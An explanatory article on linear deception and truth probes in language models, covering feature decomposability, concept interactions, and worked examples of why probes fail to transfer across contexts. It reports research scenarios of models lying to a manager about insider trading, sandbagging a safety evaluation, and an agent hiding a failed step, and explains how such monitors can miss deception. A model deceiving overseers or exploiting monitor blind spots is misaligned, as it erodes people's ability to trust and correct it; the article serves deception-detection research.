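# Context-dependent concepts in language models and the reliability of deception probes

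## Features, decomposability and what a deception probe reads

A deception probe is a linear classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and returns a score for how likely the model is to be deceiving someone. Researchers want such a score because a dishonest reply can look honest, and a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer. Probes also take little computation. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a probe needs one dot product per response and no second run of the model. Whether the score measures deception depends on how the model stores information.

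A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Much of the work on deception probes uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's computation, that an activation encodes, such as the text being in French or the sentence mentioning a bridge. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which the model writes a feature's value and a later layer, or an outside observer, can read it. The usual example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen",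 as if the space had a direction for gender. This example somewhat overstates how well such arithmetic works. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on some tests and under 30% on a larger one.

### Four properties of a representation

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, list four properties that a network's activations might have, in order of increasing strictness.

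Activations are decomposable if they split into features that each keep the same meaning whatever values the others take. A researcher who works out what a feature means can then apply that interpretation to every other input. Without decomposability, researchers would have to reinterpret each feature for every combination of the others, and thirty on-off features have about a billion combinations.

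Linearity is the claim that features correspond to directions. If feature *i* has the value *f*ᵢ and the direction *W*ᵢ, the activation *x* is a weighted sum:

*x* = *f*₁*W*₁ + *f*₂*W*₂ + *f*₃*W*₃ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the text, but only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to use this format more than others because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step.

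Decomposability and linearity are separate claims, and each can hold without the other. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle. An observer can read the day from the angle whatever else the activation encodes, but no single direction carries it. (Some authors would still call this linear: *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really several hypotheses, and that linearity need not make a feature one-dimensional.)

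The opposite case occurs in a small model trained on the board game Othello, which uses black and white stones. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for the colour of the stone on each square reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A direction for "my stone" means black when black is to move and white when white is to move. With colour as the feature, the activation is still a sum of directions, but each direction's meaning depends on whose turn it is, so decomposability fails. It holds with ownership as the feature. Both properties therefore depend on the choice of features, and the features a researcher cares about may not be the ones the model uses.

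Superposition means that a linear representation holds more features than it has dimensions. Formally, if the directions *W*ᵢ are the columns of a matrix *W*, then *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse, which is always true when features outnumber dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions and formed a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. Since the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features than a plane because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According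 to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), exponentially many features still fit when each must also be readable by a linear probe.

Basis alignment, the strictest property, means that each feature has its own neuron. Most probes read activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There is no reason to expect alignment there, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the following weights would give an identical model with different coordinates. A probe's direction therefore has to be estimated from data.

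Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread in neural networks and the other two properties to occur only sometimes. Their experiments used small networks and synthetic data, and they were cautious about applying the results to real models. Evidence since then has been mixed. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The circular representation of weekdays is evidence against the strong form. Many examples support the weak form, but a result for one feature, model, layer and dataset does not establish the same result for another. For example, a direction that separates true from false sentences about cities is not yet evidence of a direction for deceit.

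Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states the underlying assumption as *f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the activation for the text *x*, the columns of *A* are the dictionary's directions, and *z*(*x*) is a list of non-negative feature values, at most *K* of them above zero. An encoder computes *z* from the activation, a decoder multiplies *z* by *A*, and training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping *z* sparse. Researchers then label each entry of *z* by looking at the texts that make it large. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers raised its value, the model's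 replies turned towards the bridge. An SAE gives every feature one fixed direction, so anyone who treats its labels as the features' meanings assumes decomposability as well as linearity.

### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe computes

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

where *x* is an activation, *w* is a vector of the same length and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w*·*x* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation extends along *w*. There are two common ways to obtain *w*, and both need activations with labels, such as "deceptive" and "honest".

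The simpler way is to average the activations in each class and subtract the honest mean from the deceptive one. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the means were (3, 1) for the deceptive examples and (1, 0) for the honest ones. Then *w* = (2, 1). Setting *b* to −4.5 makes the score zero halfway between the two means, and a new activation (2, 2) scores 4 + 2 − 4.5 = 1.5, on the deceptive side. Al Zami and colleagues build one of their directions this way, subtracting a model's average activations while it plays honest characters from its average while it plays deceptive ones.

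Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)), and chooses the *w* and *b* that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty that keeps *w* short. It can give less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. It can also rely on any property that happens to separate the training classes, and with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples there are many such properties. The difference of means has a similar weakness because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, such as tone and topic.

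A deception probe scores each token in a reply, so those scores must be combined into one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) averages them over the reply. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that run errands across simulated apps, uses the highest token score instead.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if three deceptive replies score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and −0.3, there are six pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If every score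 changed sign, the AUROC would be 1/6, far below 0.5, but the probe would still separate the classes, with honest replies tending to score higher.

AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a monitor needs one. Researchers commonly set it so that 1% of ordinary replies score above it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) sets it using 10,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. A probe can rank replies well and still miss lies at this threshold if a new kind of conversation lowers all its scores by the same amount. Al Zami and colleagues found such a case with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On a dataset of false denials of knowledge, a probe at the middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them.

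### Falsehood, lie, deception and instruction

Researchers train truth probes, lie detectors and deception probes on quite different labels. Four things might raise a probe's score.

A lie is an assertion that the speaker disbelieves, so a speaker who is sincerely wrong says something false without lying. *Truthful AI* (2021) notes that a detector that compares statements with beliefs would therefore miss a deluded system that believes the many false things it says.

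"Belief" needs an operational definition when applied to a language model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) defines it as the position that the model's default assistant character states consistently when it has no reason to lie, and checks consistency by sampling five answers to each question. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes it is not. Training may instead have changed the belief, or taught the model to make the claim reflexively, without any underlying belief.

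*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to bring about some outcome. Deception does not require a false statement. Zhang and colleagues count a report as concealment if the agent leaves out a material fact it already knew while implying that the report is complete, although their label is based on observable conduct and does not require intent. Saying something known to be false is also not always deceptive, as when actors speak lines that their audience knows are untrue.

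An instruction to be dishonest is part of the prompt, and a model may follow it without misleading anybody. Smith and colleagues describe a borderline case in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to answer with a single letter. The model gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation makes it unlikely that the model was trying to deceive the user.

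| Case | False statement | Lie | Attempt to cause a false belief | Instruction to be dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats an error it learned in training | yes | no | no | no |
| An agent omits a failed step so that the user will think the job is done | no | no | yes | no |
| A model voices a liar in a story the user asked for | yes | disputed | no | sometimes |
| A model, told to be deceptive, states a true fact | no | no | no | yes |
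| A model playing a trading bot denies to its manager that it had a tip | yes | within the scenario | within the scenario | no |

Labelling real transcripts by these definitions is difficult, largely because beliefs and intentions are hard to establish. The table still matters for probes because one of the standard training sets consists entirely of true facts like the one in the fourth row, half under an instruction to be deceptive and half under an instruction to be honest.

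### The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, used that training set in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), the most influential study of deception probes. They trained logistic-regression probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two kinds of data.

The first kind is the instruction pair, taken from earlier work by Zou and colleagues. The user's message tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers write the reply themselves and use the same true fact in both cases, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The set has 306 pairs. Each token of the reply except the last five yields one activation, from which the probe learns to predict which instruction came before. Natarajan and colleagues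 explain that the last five tokens are left out because at "The blue whale is the" the sentence could still turn out true or false, so the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction left in the activations rather than on the finished claim.

The other training set consists of simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete incentive to tell the truth or to deceive someone else. On this set, the probe learns to predict whether the reply was deceptive.

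The tests were much more elaborate. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, it has to answer a manager who asks whether it had inside information. In the sandbagging scenario, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Another set used role-play dialogues. The released data contain 91 deceptive and 80 honest dialogues for insider trading, 420 and 512 for sandbagging, and 203 and 84 for role-play.

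Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. It caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. They called probes promising for future monitoring but said current performance was insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The threshold error does not affect the AUROCs, which remain striking. A probe trained only on prewritten true facts ranked a model's own lies about a stock trade above its honest answers, so the activations in the two situations must have something in common.

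It is still unclear what these probes pick up. The instruction-pair labels record which instruction the model was given. Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction explains 71% of the variance between such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the choice of facts explains 4.5%. They conclude that the probes pick up deceptive intent rather than content. A simpler interpretation is that the probes pick up the model's adoption of a deceptive character, which the insider-trading scenario also invites. The original probe also gave high scores to some entirely honest replies, and later work has found that probes of this type do not transfer to many datasets.

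### Where decomposability comes in

The assumption becomes visible when the formula for a linear representation goes into the formula for the probe. Let *f*_D be the value of a deception feature and *W*_D its direction. The score is then

*w*·*x* + *b* = *f*_D (*w*·*W*_D) + Σ *f*ᵢ (*w*·*W*ᵢ) + *b*

where the sum runs over all other features. Someone who reads the left-hand side as "deception" supposes that *f*_D exists and means the same thing in every conversation, and that *w*·*W*_D is the same positive number in all of them. This is the step that needs decomposability. Smith and colleagues describe such a feature, one that must activate whenever the model deceives or lies, as the easiest possible case for a detector. Their own default expectation is that a model's simpler, reflex-like forms of deception each have a mechanism of their own.

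Suppose *f*_D is 1 for deceptive replies and 0 for honest ones, and *w*·*W*_D is 2 in plain question-answering but −1 in role-play. In plain question-answering, deceptive replies score 2 and honest ones score 0, so the AUROC is 1. In role-play, deceptive replies score −1 and honest ones score 0, so the AUROC is 0. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, and flipping the probe's sign raises the AUROC to 1 in role-play but lowers it to 0 in plain question-answering.

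The other features in the sum cause a different problem by shifting the probe's scores. If fiction adds 3 to every score and *w*·*W*_D stays at 2, honest and deceptive replies score 0 and 2 in plain answers and 3 and 5 in fiction. The probe ranks replies perfectly within each setting, but a threshold of 1 flags every honest piece of fiction. If all the honest replies in a test set are fiction and all the deceptive ones are plain answers, the honest replies score 3 and the deceptive ones 2, so the AUROC is 0 even though the representation is fully decomposable. A reversed ranking on a new dataset is therefore not enough to show that decomposability has failed. To show that, an experiment has to vary honesty while holding the rest of the context fixed, then repeat the comparison in another context.

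## When two concepts in an activation do not simply add

An experiment that varies honesty in one context and then repeats the comparison in another produces a table of average activations, with a row for each value of one concept and a column for each value of the other. Let *M*[*i*,*c*] be the average in row *i* and column *c*. Statisticians split such a table as follows:

*M*[*i*,*c*] = μ + α(*i*) + β(*c*) + γ(*i*,*c*)

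Here μ is the average of the whole table, α(*i*) is the average of row *i* minus μ, and β(*c*) is the average of column *c* minus μ. The last term, γ(*i*,*c*), is the interaction, the part of the cell that μ and the separate effects of the two concepts do not account for. All four terms are vectors with the same number of dimensions as the activation. If γ is zero everywhere, moving from one column to another adds the same vector in every row.

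### A worked example

A probe turns each activation into a single score, so the same decomposition works with numbers. Suppose that a model reads true and false statements under an instruction to be honest or to lie, and that the mean scores along some direction are these (the numbers are invented):

| | Told to be honest | Told to lie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
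| False statement | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The truth effect is ±0.5 and the instruction effect is 0. In the top left cell, the truth effect predicts 0.5 but the score is 2, so the interaction is +1.5. The interaction is −1.5 for false statements under honesty and for true statements under lying, and +1.5 in the remaining cell. The squares of the four scores add up to 10. Truth contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the interaction contributes 4 × 2.25 = 9, so the interaction accounts for 90% of the variance.

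A researcher who had only the honest column would see a gap of 4 points between true and false statements and might call this a truth direction. In the lying column, the gap is −2. If every example scored its cell's mean, the AUROC would be 1 under the honest instruction and 0 under the instruction to lie. Pooling the two columns would give an AUROC of 0.75, which would suggest a mediocre but usable probe.

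In general, if the truth effect along the probe's direction is ±*a* and the interaction is ±*g*, the gap is 2(*a* + *g*) in one column and 2(*a* − *g*) in the other. The ranking reverses only if *g* is larger than *a*. A smaller interaction narrows the gap in one context and widens it in the other. A context that adds a constant to every score, as fiction did in the earlier example of a shifted threshold, is a column effect and involves no interaction.

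When each concept has two values, the interaction term γ differs only in sign across the four cells. It therefore adds one feature, the exclusive-or of truth and instruction.

### Interactions in trained networks

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, used this decomposition to settle a question from linguistics. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb. A language model might represent the verb as the sum of a component for "walk" and a component for verbs in general, or it might store a component specific to "walk" as a verb. In the first case, γ would be zero. The rows of their table are words, or "items", and the columns are grammatical classes.

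Each cell is an average over a limited number of sentences, so it contains some error, which carries over into the remainder γ. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences of each word in each class into two halves and ran the decomposition on both. If the halves give γ + *e*₁ and γ + *e*₂, with independent errors that average zero, the dot product of the two estimates averages |γ|². The squared length of a single estimate would instead average |γ|² + |*e*|², which is positive even without any interaction.

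They redrew the split two hundred times and counted a component as present if the 95% interval for its size excluded zero. This test should detect a nonexistent component about 5% of the time. They also checked the method on artificial activations whose components they had set by hand. It estimated an interaction that made up 10% of the structure at 10.1%, and it detected nonexistent interactions about as often as expected.

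Houghton and colleagues first tested whether a network forms interactions when nothing in its data requires them. They invented a language with 60 word forms, 4 classes and 400 contexts. Its rule for the next token added up the effects of the form, the class and the context and, in some versions, an interaction between form and class. They trained small networks with one hidden layer to predict the next token, in 37,800 runs across different languages and network sizes. Some hidden layers were linear, and others used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

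In languages without an interaction, the ReLU networks still formed an interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the nominal 5%. A linear layer of any width can't do this, because its output for a sum is the sum of its outputs for the parts. A single ReLU neuron can create an interaction from a plain sum. If it computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The interaction accounts for a third of the variance in that output.

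These unneeded interactions were tiny, with a median size of 0.0056 in the widest hidden layer, or about half a percent of the structure that forms and classes account for. The experiment therefore shows that interactions can come from the architecture rather than the data, but it does not explain large ones.

Houghton and colleagues found larger ones in pretrained transformers. They tested three sizes, from about 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in each of two families: OPT-BabyLM, trained repeatedly on a 100-million-word corpus of language available to children, and Pythia, trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. The sentences came from six collections of grammatically annotated English. One comparison covered 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, and another covered 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. Each word appeared at least ten times in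 each class. At the final layer, the ranges across the six models were:

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item effect, share of the item-by-class structure | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class effect, same measure | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction, same measure | 10–24% | 5–9% |
| Interaction, share of everything that varies in a token's activation | 3–8% | 2–3% |
| Share of the interaction that lies in the space of the item and class effects | 11–24% | 7–18% |

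For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the class effect in every model, and about three times as large in some Pythia models. It did not shrink in larger models. The interaction made up less than 1% of the structure at layer 0 and grew through the layers. This makes sense because at layer 0 the model has not yet used the surrounding words to determine the class.

The item and class effects were almost perpendicular, so removing the class direction left more than 99% of the item effect intact. But the interaction overlapped with the space of these effects 3.5 to 11.2 times as much as with a random space of the same dimension. It can therefore change a reading taken along a direction meant to measure only the class.

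The figures also limit how often the overlapping part could reverse that reading. Even if all of it lay along the class direction, its variance there would be at most about two thirds that of the class effect. At that ratio, the average noun use of a word would still fall on the noun side of its average verb use for most of the words, though perhaps not all.

To test whether the interaction contains information about the class, Houghton and colleagues then removed the shared class direction from each word's activations and trained a probe to distinguish that word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest model of each family, the probes were 90% and 94% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that distinguished subjects from objects were 80% and 84% accurate. Erasing the direction that a concept shares across words therefore leaves much of the information about the concept in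 the activations.

Nouns and verbs follow different words ("the walk" but "to walk"), so the interaction might come from the preceding text. To test this, Houghton and colleagues trained a map on other words to predict each token's activation from the previous token's, then measured how much of the interaction it predicted. It accounted for 8 to 21% at the final layer, and using a nonlinear map changed that by at most 3 percentage points. This control applies more directly to the averages in the table than to the probe, which used individual tokens that still carried traces of their sentences. All six models are also far smaller than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and part of speech is a more clear-cut concept than honesty.

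### Smolensky's coffee and the dispute over constituents

The idea is much older than transformers. Smolensky's *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) defended connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units, against the charge that such networks have no parts corresponding to concepts. In a 1984 debate, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested that subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee should leave its representation of coffee.

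Smolensky imagined a network that represents a cup with coffee, and subtracted its representation of an empty cup. The units active for the cup with coffee stand for features such as an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell, a brown liquid with a flat top and curved sides, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. The subtraction removes the container with its handle and leaves the rest, which represents coffee in the shape of a cup and in contact with porcelain. Starting with a can, a tree or a man with coffee would give a different result each time. Smolensky attributed features such as "brown liquid contacting porcelain" to the interaction of cup and coffee.

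The decomposition makes his point exact. For container *i*, the subtraction gives

*M*[*i*, with] − *M*[*i*, without] = [β(with) − β(without)] + [γ(*i*, with) − γ(*i*, without)]

Only the second bracket depends on the container. Smolensky thought that the resulting vectors for coffee would share a family resemblance, and that this would let them serve most of the functions that an identical symbol serves in a conventional program.

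A difference-of-means probe is computed by the same subtraction. If a researcher collects deceptive and honest replies in setting *i*, the probe's direction contains what distinguishes deception from honesty in all settings, plus what distinguishes it specifically in *i*. A direction from insider-trading dialogues may therefore contain a part specific to that setting, like porcelain in the earlier example. Averaging over many settings reduces this part, because γ averages to zero over the rows of the table, but only for settings like those in the table.

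In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought needs parts whose meaning does not depend on context. Their main evidence, which they called systematicity, was that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They argued that this is because both sentences consist of the same parts, and each part makes approximately the same contribution to every sentence in which it appears. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are exceptions, but they fit the theory, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding the phrase.

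They also suspected that researchers overestimate how much meanings shift with context. "Good" may mean the same thing in "good book" and "good rest", even though it seems to mean different things. In both, it may mean that the thing satisfies our interest in things of its kind. A good book is good to read, and a good rest leaves one refreshed. If the meaning is the same, the apparent interaction comes from misdescribing what "good" means.

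Smolensky replied that their argument applies only to networks in which single units stand for whole concepts, and that patterns spread over many units do have parts, though only approximate ones. According to Hadley, Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that Smolensky's kind of network could not explain systematicity as a matter of natural law. Hadley adds that if they were right, other existing connectionist systems would probably fail too. Smolensky later proposed vectors that encode the tree structures of the classical theory, but Fodor rejected that proposal as well in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

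For probes, how approximate the parts are matters more than whether they count as real constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a constituent's contribution to be only "approximately the same" across contexts, and Smolensky expected a family resemblance. Both positions allow for an interaction that makes up about 10% of the structure.

### Evidence that concepts nearly add

Several studies have found that adding the vectors for two concepts approximates the vector for their combination well. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's vector for a compound word, such as "bookstore", from its vectors for "book" and "store". They used 8,956 compounds and compared predicted and actual vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity across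 commercial embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI was 0.772 for addition and 0.868 for ridge regression, a fitted linear formula. Addition did just as well with made-up compounds such as "zoodough", so the models had not merely memorised the compounds.

The regression result is more relevant here. The regression also has no interaction term, since its prediction just adds a contribution from each word. A small neural network that could have represented interactions averaged only about 0.80, although better training might have improved it. Still, a cosine of 0.868 leaves roughly a quarter of the vector's squared length unexplained. A high cosine can also be misleading. The older model BERT scored 0.891 with simple addition, but its vectors for unrelated compounds were also very similar to one another, and Nagar and colleagues rated it much less compositional than the others.

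Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, did something similar with whole sentences. They took 2,458 sentences from dialogues about everyday tasks, labelled with concepts such as location, theatre name and film genre, and averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the rest, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts.

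In the models where Guo and colleagues tracked it, additive structure became stronger over training and in deeper layers, then declined at the top layer. Interactions were also found to grow with depth. Both can increase because early layers have combined little of the sentence. Guo and colleagues also name cases where addition should fail, including "hot dog", "give up" and sarcastic praise.

The effects of a model's components can also be additive. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied a copying error in Llama-3.1-8B. After the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China. They switched off three groups of attention heads, which move information between tokens, separately and in combination. They then measured how far this shifted the model back towards the right answer. Adding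 up the three groups' effects explained 57.2% of the variance in that shift, and including every interaction between the groups raised this only to 57.8%.

The remaining 42% or so must come from something else, such as differences between prompts. The result is also about how components affect the output, whereas a probe depends on how concepts combine inside one activation. Three groups of heads could have additive effects on an answer even if truth and role-play interacted strongly in the residual stream.

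None of these studies rules out the interaction in the worked example, because they measure additivity across whole vectors or outputs, while a probe reads a single direction. Suppose truth and instruction together account for 1% of the variance in an activation, and 90% of that 1% comes from their interaction. If everything else is perfectly additive, an additive model explains 99.1% of the variance, yet a probe on the truth direction still reverses. To check for the interaction, a researcher has to compute the decomposition on the probe's own scores, using examples from all four cells.

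### Combinations as features of their own

Even a large interaction along the probe's direction does not show that activations fail to decompose into features. The table of true and false statements under two instructions has four cells. Giving each cell its own feature, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 in the others, makes the activation a sum of directions again, and each feature means the same thing wherever it occurs. This works for any table, so the claim that activations decompose into features is trivially true unless it restricts which features are allowed.

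Sometimes a better choice of features removes the interaction without requiring more directions. In the Othello model, scores along the "my stone" direction are 100% interaction if the rows of the table are stone colours and the columns are whose turn it is. Describing the stones by ownership instead of colour removes the interaction. Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of "good" works in the same way.

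Where no such choice exists, representing the table takes more features. A table with *I* rows and *C* columns needs one vector for the mean, *I* − 1 for the row effects and *C* − 1 for the column effects. A full interaction can require another (*I* − 1)(*C* − 1). For the 60 forms and 4 classes of the artificial language, that means up to 177 vectors in addition to the first 63.

The number of vectors needed to represent many concepts depends on how many of the concepts interact at once. Thirty on-off concepts need 31 vectors if they simply add. If every pair can also interact, they need 435 more, which researchers could still label and check. If every combination can interact, they need more than a billion in total, and the advantage of decomposability is lost. Houghton and colleagues measured interactions between two concepts at a time, so their results do not show how a real model's interactions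 are distributed between these extremes.

Using a single feature for a concept in a particular role also makes the representation less general. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a proposal to represent "John loves the girl" with a feature for John as the one who acts. They objected that if this feature is atomic, it is no more related to a feature for John as the one acted upon than to a feature for having a handle. A system could then represent "John loves the girl" without being able to represent "the girl loves John".

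The objection also applies to detectors. If a model had unrelated features for lying to a manager and lying to an examiner, training a probe on examples of one would not help it detect the other. In the models that Houghton and colleagues tested, however, all words shared a direction for nouns and verbs, with word-specific structure on top of it. A general deception probe needs a shared direction of that kind.

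Adding features also leaves less room to keep their directions apart. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies compositional interference, which is what happens when a model has to use two concepts whose directions lie close together. The paper measures it for two directions *a*₁ and *a*₂ as half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which gives 0 for perpendicular directions and 0.5 for identical ones. For more than two directions, the measure uses the one that overlaps most with the others.

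Interference and interaction can each occur without the other. Two neighbouring features in the toy network's pentagon add perfectly, so γ is zero, but reading one picks up part of the other. Two concepts can also have perpendicular main effects and a large γ, much as nouns and verbs do in Pythia.

Lu and colleagues estimated each concept's direction separately and, without running the model on any combinations, predicted where they would fail. One test used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born, for which Llama-3.2-3B could answer each step on its own. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Interference also predicted which facts the model would fail to recall in other languages and which commands in an artificial language small transformers would misinterpret.

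There were exceptions, such as Chinese in the larger model Qwen2.5-14B. The method worked better after the researchers subtracted the average activation of each prompt type, because differences between prompt types otherwise dominated the angles.

In theory, close directions need not cause errors, because a suitable decoder can recover the features exactly if few are active and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues propose that real models decode less well than this. Their correlations fit that explanation, but they did not move two directions apart to see whether the errors disappeared. If they are right, a model that gives every combination its own direction makes more errors when it uses those features together. That would favour sharing directions across contexts and keeping combination features for cases where a sum is not good enough.

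## How an interaction between features misleads a truth probe

A truth probe is a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. It can use any feature that distinguishes the two in its training data, so it may not learn the model's direction for truth, even if the model has one that works in every context. If all the training data come from one context, the exclusive-or of truth and context separates the statements just as well as truth does. A probe that relies on this feature can make errors in other contexts.

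### Two features and their product

Let *a* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let *b* be 1 in one context and −1 in another, for instance in sentences without and with the word "not". Suppose the activation is

*x* = *a* *v*_a + *b* *v*_b + *s* *ab* *v*_ab

The product *ab* is 1 when *a* and *b* agree and −1 when they differ, so it carries the same information as their exclusive-or. The three directions are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the other two. The number *s* is the strength of the product feature relative to truth.

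A researcher now collects statements from the first context only, so *b* is always 1. The true statements average *v*_a + *v*_b + *s* *v*_ab, and the false ones average −*v*_a + *v*_b − *s* *v*_ab. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result, which does not affect the ranking, gives the difference-of-means probe:

*w* = *v*_a + *s* *v*_ab

The probe's direction includes *v*_ab because *ab* equals *a* in every training example, but it leaves out *v*_b because *b* never varied. Training in the other context would have given the direction *v*_a − *s* *v*_ab.

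The score of a new activation is

*w*·*x* = *a* + *s*² *ab* = *a*(1 + *s*²*b*)

True statements therefore score 1 + *s*² in the training context and 1 − *s*² in the other context, and false statements score the negatives of these values. The strength *s* is squared because it determines both how much of *v*_ab the activation contains and the probe's weight on *v*_ab.

In the table, the AUROCs assume independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

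| *s* | True statements, training context | True statements, other context | AUROC, training context | AUROC, other context | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | unaffected |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 | weakened |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | chance |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.25 | 0.99 | 0.16 | reversed |

The AUROC in the training context rises as transfer gets worse. The product feature acts as a second, independently noisy copy of the label, so using it improves classification as long as *b* stays the same. A researcher who compares probes by testing them on held-out statements from the same context will therefore tend to choose the one that transfers badly.

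### Training on both contexts

If half of the training statements come from each context, and each half contains as many true statements as false ones, *ab* averages zero over the true statements and zero over the false ones, so the interaction term disappears and *w* = *v*_a. True statements then score 1 in either context. With *s* = 1.5 and the noise assumed above, balancing the training set this way lowers the AUROC in the first context from 0.99 to 0.92 and raises it in the second from 0.16 to 0.92.

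A difference-of-means probe needs more than a few examples from the second context to rank statements there correctly. If a share *q* of the statements comes from the first context, the probe is *v*_a + *s*(2*q* − 1)*v*_ab. With *s* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, true statements in the second context still score −0.8. At this value of *s*, the probe ranks true statements above false ones in the second context only when more than 28% of the data comes from that context. Logistic regression can work with a smaller share because its loss directly penalises misclassified examples.

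More data from the first context would not help. This fits a result from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that data diversity improved transfer more than volume did.

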